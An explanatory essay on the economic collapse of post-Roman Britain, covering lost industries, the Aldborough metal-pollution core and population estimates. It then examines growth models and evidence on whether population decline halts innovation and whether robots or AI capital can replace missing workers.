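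Iron was cheap because thousands of people worked at making it. *Scavenging Iron from the Ruins of Roman Britain* (2025) reports that a 2012 article by the historian Robin Fleming, *Recycling in Britain after the Fall of Rome's Metal Economy*, cites an estimate of more than 2,200 tons of new iron a year in the second and third centuries. That is about a kilogram a year per person if Britain had two million people. At Inchtuthil, a first-century fort in Scotland, archaeologists found almost a million nails in standard sizes. The longer ones contained more steel because they had to withstand more hammering. The Romans achieved this by dividing the work, not through a secret technique. Charcoal burners, smelters and smiths each did one step, and merchants moved the metal between them.

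The loss of mortared stone and brick affected fewer people. About 90 per cent of the population lived in the countryside, according to Gresham College's *Landscapes of Roman Britain*, and most households never had a stone building.

### When did these goods disappear?

The dates for coins are the most reliable because coins carry the name of the emperor who issued them. Moorhead and Walton, in *Coinage at the End of Roman Britain*, found that almost no new bronze coins arrived after about 395. The table combines their dates with those for other goods.

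| | End of supply or large-scale production | Return |
|---|---|---|
| New coins | Bronze about 395, silver soon after 402, gold soon after 408 | Silver coins around 700 |
| Newly smelted iron | Faltered in the late fourth century | Grew in the 600s, commercial by the mid-700s |
| Wheel-made pottery | Early fifth century | About 700 |
| Newly quarried stone for churches | Fifth century | Eleventh century |

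People kept using old coins for a while. They clipped silver from the edges but left the emperor's head intact, probably so the coins would still pass as money. Some researchers think this continued until about 420, and *The End of Roman Pottery Production in Southern Britain* (2016) argues that parts of the country may have used money for longer.

The end of pottery is harder to date, because archaeologists date pots by the coins found with them. Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming explain in *The Perils of Periodization* (2016) that a pot found with a coin of 395 could be from that year or from decades later. They identify a group of "slightly odd pots" that local potters probably made after the large producers had failed or stopped delivering. Some are miniature or lopsided copies of familiar types. At Bestwall Quarry in Dorset, some of the last potters used badly prepared clay and lined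 their kilns clumsily. The craft therefore seems to have faded over a generation or two, more gradually than the usual dating suggests.

### Was it a smaller economy or a different one?

In *The Fall of Rome* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that the economy after Roman rule had lost whole industries and trade networks, and was not the old one "reduced in scale". In the terms used earlier, the contraction was extensive. His best example is the potter's wheel, which was absent from Britain for almost 300 years. Changing fashions might explain why people stopped building in Roman styles, but they are a less likely reason to give up the wheel, which is a quick way to make thin, even pots.

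Luxury goods survived better than cheap ones. The grave of an East Anglian ruler buried at Sutton Hoo in the early seventh century contained superb gold jewellery, much of it made locally. It also contained a rather rough pottery bottle that was probably a prized import because it was made on a wheel, though a peasant in Roman times could have owned a better one.

Ward-Perkins also thinks Britain's economy sank below its pre-Roman level. Iron Age Britons had silver coins, imported wine and potteries that sold across whole regions. None of these was reliably present in the fifth and sixth centuries. This decline is hard to explain simply, since Iron Age Britons had all three without a Roman government.

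Fleming's *The Material Fall of Roman Britain* lists more losses. According to a summary of the book in Boston College's *School Notes* (2021), iron and copper smelting, plank-making, quarrying, commercial butchery, horticulture and tanning largely disappeared, along with kiln-fired pottery and stone building. Many fruits, herbs and vegetables that the Romans had introduced died out because they needed gardeners, and some did not return for a thousand years.

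People made up for some of these losses by scavenging. Fleming (2018) reports in *The ritual recycling of Roman building material* that most copper-alloy and lead objects from lowland Britain in the fifth and early sixth centuries contain reused Roman metal. At Bath, someone hacked the lead clamps out of the temple buildings before the buildings collapsed around 450. At Cadbury in Somerset, people cooked in burial urns taken from cemeteries two centuries old, according to *Britain after Rome* in the London Review of Books. Most villages still had a smith who could reforge scrap, but few had anyone who could make iron from ore.

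One reviewer of *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300–525 CE* (2023) suggests that this was "a change rather than a fall", because Fleming concentrates on typically Roman goods and says less about people who had never depended on them. This criticism is fair for stone houses and imported herbs, but less convincing for nails and cooking pots, which ordinary people had used and then had to do without.

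### What the mud at Aldborough contains

The strongest evidence against a general collapse comes from Aldborough in North Yorkshire, once a Roman town and a centre of metalworking. For *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (2025), Loveluck, Millett and colleagues took a sediment core nearly six metres long from an old river channel 500 metres from the town. Floods had deposited layers of silt there, and metal particles from nearby furnaces had settled on each layer.

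The researchers measured 56 elements in samples from the upper part of the core. To separate pollution from ordinary soil, they divided the amounts of iron, lead and silver by the amount of titanium, which comes from natural dust. Smelting lead ore also releases silver, copper and zinc. Arsenic and phosphorus levels that rise and fall with iron are a sign of iron smelting. The researchers dated the sediment using pollen, four radiocarbon dates and two measurements of when sediment grains were last exposed to light.

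| Period, according to the dating model | Iron | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Late fourth to mid-fifth century | Slight decline | Small decline from a low level |
| Mid-fifth to mid-sixth century | Continuous rise | Small rise |
| Second half of the sixth century | Sharp fall | Sustained fall |
| Seventh century | Recovery from the early 600s | Low, with short periods of production |
| Ninth century | Dramatic rise, to more than twice later medieval levels by about 900 | High until mid-century |

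The method works well where written records exist to check it. Lead pollution falls around 1536, when Henry VIII closed the monasteries and scrap lead from their roofs flooded the market. Iron falls around 1351, just after the Black Death. Lead shows no effect from the plague, but the local lead industry was already in recession by then.

The dates before about 1100 are much less certain. One sample, from 1.02 metres down, gave a date that did not fit the others, which widens the margin of error for the whole period from about 345 to 1100. The sample came from close to the layers in which iron rises and then falls in the sixth century. The model also assigns only nine centimetres of sediment to nearly two centuries, from the mid-fourth to the early or mid-sixth. Loveluck and colleagues are confident only of changes that lasted several decades, so the sixth-century fall could have started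 well before or after 550.

The pollution measurements also begin only around 345, when metal production was already low, so they can't show whether fifth-century output was close to the Roman peak of the second and third centuries. Arsenic follows iron only from the early sixth century, so some of the fifth-century iron pollution may have come from smiths reworking scrap.

*Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left* (2025), Antiquity's news release about the study, overgeneralizes by applying the results to the whole of Britain. The paper itself suggests that "islands" of metal producers survived, which is more plausible and is enough to refute the idea that every skilled industry vanished.

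### Why would iron survive when pottery did not?

If trade becomes difficult, people will go on buying iron long after they have stopped buying pots. Every farm needs a knife and an axe, which a family can't easily make at home, and iron is valuable enough for its weight to be worth carrying a long way on bad roads. A cooking pot is heavy, cheap and breakable, and anyone can shape a crude one by hand and bake it in a bonfire.

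Yorkshire's metalworkers also had ore, fuel and experienced colleagues close together. Smiths in the south needed less new iron because they could reuse nails and clamps from ruined towns and villas. Most of the earlier evidence for collapse came from the south-east, according to Chemistry World's report on the core. But Ward-Perkins says the potter's wheel disappeared throughout Britain, so people near Aldborough probably had no wheel-made bowls even though they had locally made axes.

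Fleming reports that the few known smelting sites of the fifth and sixth centuries usually contain only a few kilograms of waste, whereas Roman sites have enormous heaps. Small workshops near each farming district could explain both the small amounts of waste and a steady output around Aldborough. If so, Britain would mainly have lost the mass production of cheap goods for distant customers.

### How many people lived in Britain?

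Nobody counted the inhabitants of Roman Britain. *One British Thing* (2019) lists estimates ranging from 2.5 million to 3.66 million, and a newer range of 1.75 to 2.25 million for the late Roman period. The newer range draws on a survey of excavated rural settlements, which suggests that the population peaked in the second century and then declined a little. The archaeologist Martin Millett, who once argued for nearly four million, suspects that the survey's figures are too low.

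The figures for the following centuries are less reliable. Deacon, in *Cornwall's population history before 1750*, mentions a population "well under 2 million" by the 600s, but no direct count supports this. The next real evidence is Domesday Book, a survey of English land and landholders from 1086. It leaves out many people, and *English medieval population* gives estimates for England that year from 1.11 million to nearly 2 million.

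Between Roman times and 1086, the population may have fallen by as much as 70 per cent or risen slightly, depending on which estimates are compared. The areas differ too, since Roman Britain included Wales. Local figures point to a moderate fall. Lawson, in *Historical Research Notes*, estimates that Kent had about 110,000 people in Roman times and 75,000 in 1086, a fall of 32 per cent. The population was probably at its lowest centuries before Domesday Book, so the full decline was larger than such comparisons suggest. A loss of about half is possible, but this is a guess.

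### Did fewer people destroy the markets?

Ward-Perkins thinks the potter's wheel disappeared because too few customers remained to support specialist potters, though he admits that this is "hard to credit". A rough calculation shows why the explanation is hard to believe. Suppose a full-time potter needs 1,000 households, or 5,000 people, as regular customers. The table shows how far from the workshop they would live if the population were spread evenly over England and Wales.

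| Population | Distance to the furthest customer needed |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 11 km |
| 1 million | 15 km |
| 200,000 | 35 km |

Halving the population adds only four kilometres to the distance a potter must travel to reach enough customers, which hardly explains why a whole country lost the potter's wheel. A tenfold fall would be a serious problem for a potter with a handcart. But the potter would have the same problem if two million people remained and only one household in ten could still afford pots. Ward-Perkins could therefore be right that potters lost their customers, even if most of the population survived.

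Later history also counts against population decline as the main cause. By about 700, potters at Ipswich were using the wheel again, although the population was probably still well below its Roman level. England in 1086 had perhaps 1.5 million people, yet it had coins, towns and a thriving iron industry. England kept all these crafts after the Black Death, and no source records a disaster on that scale in Britain around 400. If the population had shrunk by 1 per cent a year from 400, it would have fallen by only 26 per cent by 430, when much of the damage had been done.

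### What else happened at the time?

The possible causes can be compared by date.

| Possible cause | Date | Fit with losses between about 380 and 430 |
|---|---|---|
| End of coin supply and army pay | About 395 to 410 | Good |
| Migration across the North Sea | From about 400 to 420 at the earliest, then for generations | Mostly too late |
| Bubonic plague | From the 540s | More than a century too late |
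| Population loss | Perhaps slow from the second century, with a larger fall at an unknown date | Unknown |

Plague is the easiest to rule out as a cause of the first losses, but migration is more complicated. *The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool*, a 2022 study of ancient DNA, found that up to 76 per cent of the ancestry of early medieval people in eastern England came from across the North Sea. That share could be high because many newcomers arrived or because few local people were left, so it doesn't measure the fall in population. Newcomers also added potential customers.

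Some researchers think a turn to colder, wetter conditions around 400 ruined upland farms, but the date of this change is disputed (Henry 2026, *Fractured Britannia*). Many archaeologists think farmers changed how they used their land more than they abandoned it. If so, the countryside did not empty in the early fifth century.

### Did the end of the state do it?

Much of the buying and selling in Roman Britain began with taxes. A farmer sold grain for bronze coins, exchanged the coins for gold at a money changer and paid the tax. The government used gold and silver to pay soldiers and officials, who spent their wages. It also took grain and cattle directly. Henry reports estimates that it took, in total, between a quarter and two-thirds of what farmers produced beyond their own needs.

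The army was a large customer as well as a source of coins. Potters at Crambeck in Yorkshire supplied forts up to 180 kilometres away, some of them across the Pennines, probably under a military contract. In 407 a general in Britain declared himself emperor as Constantine III and took troops to the continent. Two years later the Britons expelled his officials. After that, nobody collected the taxes or paid any soldiers who remained, and the army's suppliers lost their best customer.

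Farmers may even have eaten better once the tax collectors had gone. But they no longer had to take grain to market, and without new coins it was harder to sell a little grain to one person and buy a few nails from another. Towns that had depended on taxes, troops and trade were left with little to support them.

This account fits the dates well, but the loss of new coins may not be enough to explain the collapse. Gerrard (2013), in *The Ruin of Roman Britain*, notes that new coins also stopped reaching much of northern Gaul shortly after 402. Yet Simon Esmonde Cleary (2022), reviewing Fleming's book, points out that there was largely no comparable collapse across the Channel, and complains that Fleming takes Britain's collapse for granted without explaining why it was so much worse. One possible reason is that Roman commanders and then Frankish kings went on governing northern Gaul, while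 Britain broke up into small territories. A region may be able to survive losing its coin supply if someone still keeps the roads safe and collects taxes.

The state also can't explain why Britain ended up with less than it had before the Romans came. Esmonde Cleary offers part of an answer. By the late fourth century, much of Britain's pottery came from fewer, larger potteries that relied on the empire's security and transport. Iron Age potters had sold within their own region. If large producers had since driven most small ones out of business, few local workshops were left to take over when the large ones closed. A country can therefore fall below where it started if its older, simpler industries have disappeared in the meantime.

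### Or did each make the other worse?

The state's collapse and population loss could also have made each other worse. When towns failed, the tenth or so of the population that did not live off the land lost its income. Some of these people would have moved away, married later or died younger, leaving the surviving craftsmen with even fewer customers. Poorer people would have paid less to any local ruler who tried to repair a road or guard a market, which would have made trade even harder.

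The end of the state probably started the collapse, and a shrinking population may have deepened it and slowed the recovery. This explanation is probably closer to what happened than either cause alone, but only the first part is well supported. The end of government and the loss of industries can be dated to within a few decades, but no evidence shows how quickly the population fell in response or whether its fall did much further damage.

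The Aldborough core allows a rough comparison with the effects of population loss alone. Loveluck and colleagues suggest that plague might explain the fall in metal production in the later sixth century. DNA from a grave in eastern England confirms that plague had reached the country by then. Iron production recovered by the early seventh century and later grew far beyond its former level. If plague was the cause, population loss interrupted this industry for a few decades, whereas the events around 400 ended other industries for centuries. But the dating is imprecise, and the study has no direct evidence that plague reached Aldborough.

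### The city of Rome

The city of Rome shrank much more than Britain did. Most estimates put its population in the first century AD between half a million and a million. By about 530 it may have had 100,000 people or fewer, and after the wars of the next two decades only a few tens of thousands. These figures are rough, but there is little doubt that the population fell tenfold.

Rome had grown large because its government took grain from the provinces. From the 330s Egypt's grain went to the new capital, Constantinople. In 439 the Vandals captured Carthage, and Rome lost control of the African grain it had come to depend on. Many people left or died because the city could no longer feed them, so in Rome the state lost power first and much of the population loss followed. Popes later fed the poor with grain from church estates, many of which were in Sicily.

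In 537 a Gothic army besieged Rome and cut its aqueducts. The great public baths closed for good. The flour mills, which had run on aqueduct water, also stopped, so the defenders built new ones on boats in the Tiber. Later rulers repaired some aqueducts, but the much smaller city did not need them all. Most residents gathered near the river, and vineyards and fields covered much of the land inside the walls. Buildings lasted longest if someone had a use for them. The Pantheon became a church in 609. Scavengers dug metal out of the Colosseum, which contained 300 tons of iron clamps by one estimate in Harvard Gazette's *Medieval recycling* (2010).

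Yet Rome kept the crafts that Britain lost. Its potters still used the wheel, its mint still struck coins, and in the early seventh century Pope Honorius I built the church of Sant'Agnese in brick and mortar. A few tens of thousands of people were enough to support these trades, with a rich church placing orders and ships still arriving from Sicily and the eastern Mediterranean. Those regions had not lost nine-tenths of their people, as Rome had.

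## Would a shrinking population end the growth of living standards?

A small population can keep its existing skills, as early medieval Rome kept its potters and builders, but still be slow to discover anything new. Living standards have risen for two centuries mainly because people kept finding better ways of doing things, such as growing more grain on the same field or making cheaper batteries. Some economists predict that this progress would almost stop if the population kept falling. Others find that countries with fewer births have grown faster.

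### How an idea differs from a tool

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Ten times as many bakers need ten times as many ovens, for example, but they can all follow the same recipes.

A larger population therefore has an advantage. It has more people who might work out a better recipe, and everyone benefits when one of them does. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put this into a simple model in which each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, so that

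growth rate of technology = research productivity per person × population

Kremer also assumed, like Malthus, that for most of history better technology fed more people but left each about as poor as before. Under these assumptions, population grows as fast as technology allows, and its growth rate should be proportional to its size. If it were exactly proportional, the last column of the table, calculated from Kremer's data, would be constant.

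| Year | World population | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |

The early figures are rough guesses, but the population's growth rate rose several hundredfold as the population grew. The pattern ended around 1970, when people in richer countries were having fewer children. This evidence can't rule out that something else sped up the growth of both technology and population, although Kremer points out that few things have grown at an ever faster rate for so long.

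A second test avoids part of this problem. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from one another. By 1500 the Old World, the largest and most populous region, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and calendars, then Australia and then Tasmania. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the five regions had a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order at random. But population was not the Old World's only advantage, since it also had most of the animals worth taming, and researchers dispute how much technology Tasmania lost.

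These regions had no contact with each other. Kremer did not expect a country's own population to matter when ideas can travel between countries. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was much richer, because it had the skills and institutions to use inventions from elsewhere.

Survivors of a large decline might be richer, and richer people might invent more. Kremer worked out how strong this effect would have to be to make up for the missing inventors, using the same shares for land, capital and labour as the imaginary country described earlier. In that country, a tenfold fall in population raised output per worker by at most 39 per cent, once owners had adjusted their capital. Each survivor would have to invent ten times as much, so inventiveness would have to rise with the seventh power of income, which is hard to believe.

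### A ceiling on knowledge

Kremer's simple equation fits recent decades badly. The world's population more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, yet productivity growth in rich countries did not speed up. The economist Charles Jones explains this by assuming that ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens to such a model when population falls. In its simplest form,

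growth rate of knowledge = *αN* ÷ *A*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of people and *A* is knowledge, measured so that doubling it doubles output per head. *α* is a constant, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones takes a value of about 3 for *β* from case studies of research. With that value, each doubling of knowledge means that eight times as many people are needed to keep knowledge growing at the same rate.

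By this equation, *A*^*β* rises by *βαN* a year, so each person adds the same amount to it for every year they live. If population falls at a rate *η* for ever, the total number of years that all future people will live is finite. It equals today's population divided by *η*. At 1 per cent a year, that is as many years of life as today's population would live in a century if it stayed the same size. Adding up everyone's contributions gives a ceiling. If *g* is today's growth rate,

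final knowledge ÷ today's knowledge = (1 + *βg*/*η*)^(1/*β*)

With *g* at 2 per cent, *η* at 1 per cent and *β* at 3, the ceiling is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9, so living standards would never quite double. The table compares this case over time with one in which the population stays constant.

| Years from now | Shrinking population | Living standards (today = 1) | Growth per year | Living standards if population is constant | Growth per year |
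|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 2.0% | 1.00 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 61% | 1.50 | 0.36% | 1.59 | 0.50% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.69 | 0.15% | 1.91 | 0.29% |
| 230 | 10% | 1.86 | 0.03% | 2.45 | 0.14% |
| For ever | 0 | 1.91 | 0 | No limit | Close to 0 |

Most of the slowdown in the first fifty years would happen even if the population did not shrink, because ideas get harder to find. The shrinking population adds to the slowdown, and its effect grows with time.

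Growth ends in each of the following cases, but the ceiling depends a good deal on the assumptions. Jones's example starts from productivity growth of 1 per cent, which gives a ceiling of 1.6. The ceiling rises to 1.9 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, because losing some of them then matters less and the same case studies imply a *β* of only 2. If ideas did not get harder to find at all, the ceiling would be 2.7.

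### What if the decline stops at a tenth?

Growth stops completely only if the population keeps shrinking towards zero. Jones notes that a small but constant population keeps finding new ideas, so its living standards rise without limit, though more and more slowly.

If nine-tenths of the world's people disappeared tomorrow, *N* would fall to a tenth of its size and *A* would stay the same, so the growth rate would drop immediately from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Every later advance would take ten times as long, and living standards would double in about 1,170 years instead of 117. If the larger population had been duplicating some of its research, growth would drop only to about 0.36 per cent.

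These effects would not make anyone poorer than people are today. In the very long run, the smaller world would have a little less than half the knowledge it would have had if its population had not shrunk. Eden and Kuruc's scale effect likewise implies that people would be about half as productive as they could have been, though they may still be more productive than they are now.

The model also treats everyone as a potential inventor, although only about one person in a thousand works as a researcher. In South Korea the share is close to one in a hundred. If a world of 800 million people matched South Korea, it would have more than half as many researchers as the world has today. That would help a lot, but it could happen only once, and an ageing society would have to spare those people from nursing and other work.

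Better education might help in a similar way. But Jones told Stanford GSB that it is hard to imagine one highly educated person making up for a billion people who include an Einstein or an Edison. For education to sustain growth forever, sixteen years of school would have to teach each generation more than the last. *Labor Market Adjustments to Population Decline* (Hellwagner and Weber, 2024) describes other economists' models in which people keep adding to their skills and growth continues despite a falling population. These models may be right for a few generations, which would make them useful for planning pensions even if they don't hold in the very long run.

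Jones's assumption that knowledge never becomes obsolete is too optimistic. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and crop diseases overcome resistant varieties of wheat, so some research is needed just to maintain current treatments and yields. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which part of existing knowledge becomes obsolete every year. If Jones's model included this, knowledge would peak and then decline while the population kept shrinking. With *β* at 3 and a population that falls by 1 per cent a year, knowledge would eventually shrink by about a third of a per cent a year, provided at least that share became obsolete each year.

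### Can a government act too late?

In Jones's model, parents have too few children because they don't consider that a child might invent something useful to everyone, so a government could improve matters by encouraging larger families. But the benefit of an extra child falls as the population shrinks, because each new person adds little to a stock of knowledge that is already huge compared with the number of people left.

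Jones models a population that falls by half a per cent a year. If the government acts early, the best policy leads to population and income that grow for ever. If it waits until productivity growth is below about 0.1 per cent a year, the best policy leads to permanent decline instead. In the model, productivity growth that starts at 1 per cent a year takes about 240 years to fall to that level, by which time the population would be down by 70 per cent. A population that shrank to a tenth of its original size at this rate would therefore pass that point.

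In the model, more births would speed up discovery at any date, even though Jones told Stanford GSB that a policy adopted too late "doesn't work". After the turning point, the extra births are no longer worth the effort to a family that cares about both its income and its number of descendants, but they could still be worthwhile under a different standard of welfare. In the growing society that the early policy leads to, people spend 46 per cent of their time producing and raising children, compared with an eighth now, and their incomes grow by only 0.43 per cent a year. The turning point is therefore more interesting as theory than as a deadline for governments.

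### Would innovation come to a halt?

The economist Robin Hanson makes a starker prediction in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that the amount of innovation depends on the size of the world economy, so in a shrinking economy "innovation grinds to a halt". He adds that firms would undo some earlier progress. In a shrinking market, they would move from large automated plants with high fixed costs back to simpler methods that cost more per item. They would also keep patching old, complicated systems that they now replace from time to time.

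A reader objected that a smaller economy would still innovate, only more slowly. Hanson answered that each year's discoveries would shrink toward zero as a fraction of everything already discovered. That is true if the decline never ends, but if the population levels off at a tenth of its peak, Hanson's rule predicts innovation at up to a tenth of its peak rate, much like the sudden fall in Jones's model.

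Hanson's *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on Overcoming Bias, also estimates how much progress remains if the economy grows for another thirty years and then shrinks for ever. With a fertility rate of about 1.5, the world would see as much further innovation as in 73 years of ordinary growth. The figure is 58 years at a rate of 1.05 and 92 years at 1.68. About 43 of the 73 years' worth would come after the peak. If living standards grew by 2 per cent in an ordinary year, the innovation after the peak would raise them about 2.4-fold. That is more than Jones's ceiling allows, although Hanson's forecast sounds bleaker. Hanson assumes that new ideas are no harder to find than old ones were.

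Hanson expects innovation to pause for centuries, unless human-level AI arrives, which could replace the missing inventors. *Declining fertility rates* (2023) quotes his worry that a culture of innovation, once lost, might be hard to restart because people naturally resist change. This is possible, but he offers no historical case. A century of low population after the Black Death did not stop invention in Europe, which got the printing press around 1450, before its population had recovered.

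### Why did countries with fewer births grow faster?

Countries with low birth rates in 1950 have since done better than others, which is surprising if people are the source of growth. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) studies this in 107 countries. It uses births rather than the present number of workers because growth can itself increase the population, by attracting migrants and helping people live longer. Someone born in 1950 started work around 1970, and their parents could not have known how fast the economy would grow after that.

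The researchers therefore relate the birth rate in one year to growth that starts twenty years later, and compare countries with similar initial incomes and similar numbers of younger and older workers. They find no effect before the smaller generation reaches working age, and a growing effect afterwards. One fewer birth per hundred people is followed by about 25 per cent more output per working-age adult 40 years after the births, and about 34 per cent more after 60 years. (MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) reports these as 22 and 29 per cent, which are log points.) In 1950 the United States had 1.6 fewer births per hundred people than Mexico. The researchers estimate that this explains about three-quarters of the difference in the two countries' later growth.

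A similar pattern appears within the United States. NBER reports that, across 722 local labour markets, one fewer birth per hundred people in 1940 was associated with about 15 log points more wage growth between 1960 and 2020.

Acemoglu and colleagues think that a shortage of young workers pushes firms to automate. When there are fewer young people, their wages rise, so a firm saves more by buying a machine that does their work. The argument works only for technology that replaces workers. Scarcity would discourage people from inventing a better hand tool, because a firm with fewer workers to use it would gain less from it.

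Several findings fit this account. Countries with fewer births went on to have more capital, export more high-tech goods and take out a larger share of their patents in computing and in industries that use a lot of labour. Their productivity rose about 15 log points more over 30 years. The evidence on automation patents is weaker and statistically significant only in the first decade. Lower birth rates could also have brought more women into work, kept people in school longer or moved them off the land, but none of these explained much.

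The technology does not have to raise output very much in this range. Fifty years after a one-point drop in the birth rate, the working-age population is about 15 per cent smaller. At labour's usual share of income, that alone would reduce total output by about 9 per cent, so technology and investment have to add roughly 10 per cent to offset it. If the working-age population fell tenfold, they would have to quadruple output.

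### Soldiers and civilians

Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older, and the main results can't separate the two effects. To find out which one matters, Acemoglu and colleagues studied deaths in the Second World War. Civilian deaths reduced the population at all ages, while military deaths mostly removed young men.

Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1 per cent of the population were associated with income per head about 9.5 per cent higher in 1985, while the same share of civilian deaths was associated with income about 3.5 per cent lower. The researchers conclude that a scarcity of young workers raises income, but that a smaller population in itself does not.

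This matters more for a large decline than the main result does. If the population settled at a tenth of its old size, the scarcity of young workers would end, just as the extra cost of pensions would. Firms would then lose this reason to automate. The effect of population size would remain, and it is negative in the wartime figures.

But the figures are too imprecise to support much on their own. The civilian effect could be due to chance, although it is clearer among the 18 countries with good data on age, where the military effect could be due to chance. Wars also change more than population. Poland lost about a sixth of its people, nearly all of them civilians, and had a centrally planned economy in 1985. Germany and Japan lost many soldiers and then grew fast as they rebuilt. Comparing regions within one country avoids some of these problems. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of France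 in which regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later patented more labour-saving technology.

### What happened when workforces actually shrank?

Most countries in the 2026 study had growing populations throughout, differing only in how fast they grew. Hellwagner and Weber, of Germany's Institute for Employment Research, looked for periods of decline. They collected yearly figures for sixteen advanced economies from as far back as 1875 to 2019, and estimated separately what happens when the working-age population grows and when it shrinks. Like Acemoglu and colleagues, they used past births to isolate population changes that the economy had not caused.

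They estimate that, during a period of decline, an unexpected 1 per cent drop grows to about 3.3 per cent over ten years. By then the share of working-age people in the labour force is 1.3 per cent higher, and capital per hour of work has also risen because firms have not cut their equipment as fast as they lost workers. Output per working-age person is about 1 per cent higher, but this difference could be due to chance. Real wages do not change significantly, and unemployment does not fall.

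Productivity is flat or slightly down. The extra capital alone should have raised it by about 0.4 per cent, so something else must have reduced it. A burst of labour-saving invention would have had the opposite effect, but it may be too early to see one, since ten years is a short time to invent machines and install them across an economy. The gains in the 2026 study build up over several decades.

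The two studies also show that the choice of measure matters, since output per working-age adult can rise because each worker produces more or because more adults have jobs. Hellwagner and Weber attribute most of the small rise they found to more people joining the labour force. Once everyone who can work does, a country can't make up for further losses this way.

### How solid is the 2026 result?

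The economics blogger Noah Smith points out that the link between births and growth across countries weakens as the researchers account for more differences between the countries. After adjusting for education, urbanisation and region, the estimated effect over fifty years falls from 23 log points to 4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that so many adjustments leave too little variation to measure anything. Both points are fair, but the second means these data can't separate the effect of a low birth rate from the effects of whatever else countries with low birth rates had in common. An estimate using two 25-year periods holds up somewhat better, at 11 log points.

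The American results are less sensitive to such adjustments, but Smith still doubts them because people can move from Gary, Indiana, to Boston. If talented people and high-tech firms gathered in Boston after 1970, its wages would have risen faster whatever its birth rate had been in 1940.

Smith also objects to the claim that total output did not suffer. The study found no clear effect, but its margin of error is so wide that one fewer birth per hundred people could have been associated with total output anywhere from about 22 per cent lower to 30 per cent higher.

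However, Smith cites a study in which American states that aged faster had slower productivity growth. He also cites one by the economist Fumio Hayashi, in which falling birth rates helped countries with fertility above replacement but harmed those below it. Acemoglu and colleagues re-examined both studies and found that the results depend on which places and adjustments are included. Hayashi's distinction would matter a great deal if it held, because almost all the experience of low birth rates before 1980 comes from countries near or above replacement.

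### Do the findings conflict?

In the models described here, an idea from anywhere eventually reaches everyone, so growth depends on the number of people in all the countries that create ideas. Kremer makes the same point with the example of Belgium and Zaire. A country with few births can do well in these models by using what other people discover. Acemoglu and colleagues are therefore wrong about these models when they write that their results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. Smith makes the same mistake by listing Kremer and Jones among the research that the study contradicts.

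Because the study compares countries over the same years, it also leaves out any effect that all countries share. If the tripling of the world's population brought more inventions to everyone, the study would not measure that benefit. Hellwagner and Weber's method also leaves out shared effects.

An invented example shows how much this could hide. Suppose new ideas from around the world add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth everywhere, and a shortage of young workers adds 0.5 in countries with few births. (The 2026 study's estimate for one fewer birth per hundred people is 0.46.) Then the world's population falls to a tenth of its former size, and the flow of new ideas falls by the same proportion.

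| | Growth with many births | Growth with few births | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| World of 8 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.5 points |
| World of 800 million | 0.15% | 0.65% | 0.5 points |

A researcher who compared countries would find the same benefit from low birth rates in both worlds, even though growth had fallen by two-thirds or more.

Even the 0.5 points might disappear, because somebody has to invent the labour-saving machines, and fewer factories would be left to buy them. Suppose designing a robot costs 500 million and 100,000 factories could each save 10,000 by using it. The total saving is 1 billion, which justifies the design cost. With only 10,000 factories, each would have to save 50,000 to cover that cost. Workers would have to become very scarce to raise the saving per factory that much. If only some countries shrink, the robot's makers can still sell it to the rest.

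Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the coming declines are outside the range of their evidence. Their study gives good reason to doubt that a country becomes poorer just because it has fewer births than its neighbours. To predict the effects of a worldwide decline, we have only models like Jones's and the long history Kremer studied, during which populations mostly grew.

Jones's ceiling also applies mainly to the countries that already use the best technology. Average income in the United States is about six times the world average. Even if nobody invented anything new, most of the world's people could still become several times richer by adopting existing technology.

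## Can machines take the place of the missing people?

A large population decline may make it harder to fill four roles that people have in an economy: doing tasks, discovering ideas, preserving skills by practising and teaching them, and buying what others make. Machines may be able to take over only some of these roles. For example, a robot can lay bricks, but it doesn't add to the demand for houses because it doesn't need one.

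### Can machines do the work?

Ageing countries have already replaced some of their workers with robots. In a 2022 study, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that ageing leaves factories short of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work. If a robot that does one person's job costs 35,000 a year, firms have no reason to use it when the wage is 30,000, but they do once the shortage raises the wage to 40,000. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) reports that the countries with the most old people for each person of working age also have the most robots per worker. Ageing is probably only part of the reason, because some of these countries, such as Germany and Japan, also make a lot of cars, and carmaking uses many robots in any country.

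In Yango's model, firms use workers, ordinary capital and AI capital, which is a separate stock of machines that can do some of the workers' tasks. In the model, 10 per cent more AI capital raises output by 1.4 per cent and wages by 0.35 per cent. Because output rises faster than wages, workers' share of income falls from 53 per cent to about 52.5. Ageing also raises wages in the model, because people who expect to live longer save more for retirement and their savings pay for more machines.

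The effect on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily AI can replace workers. Yango assumes an elasticity of 2, and wages would fall if it were above about 3.

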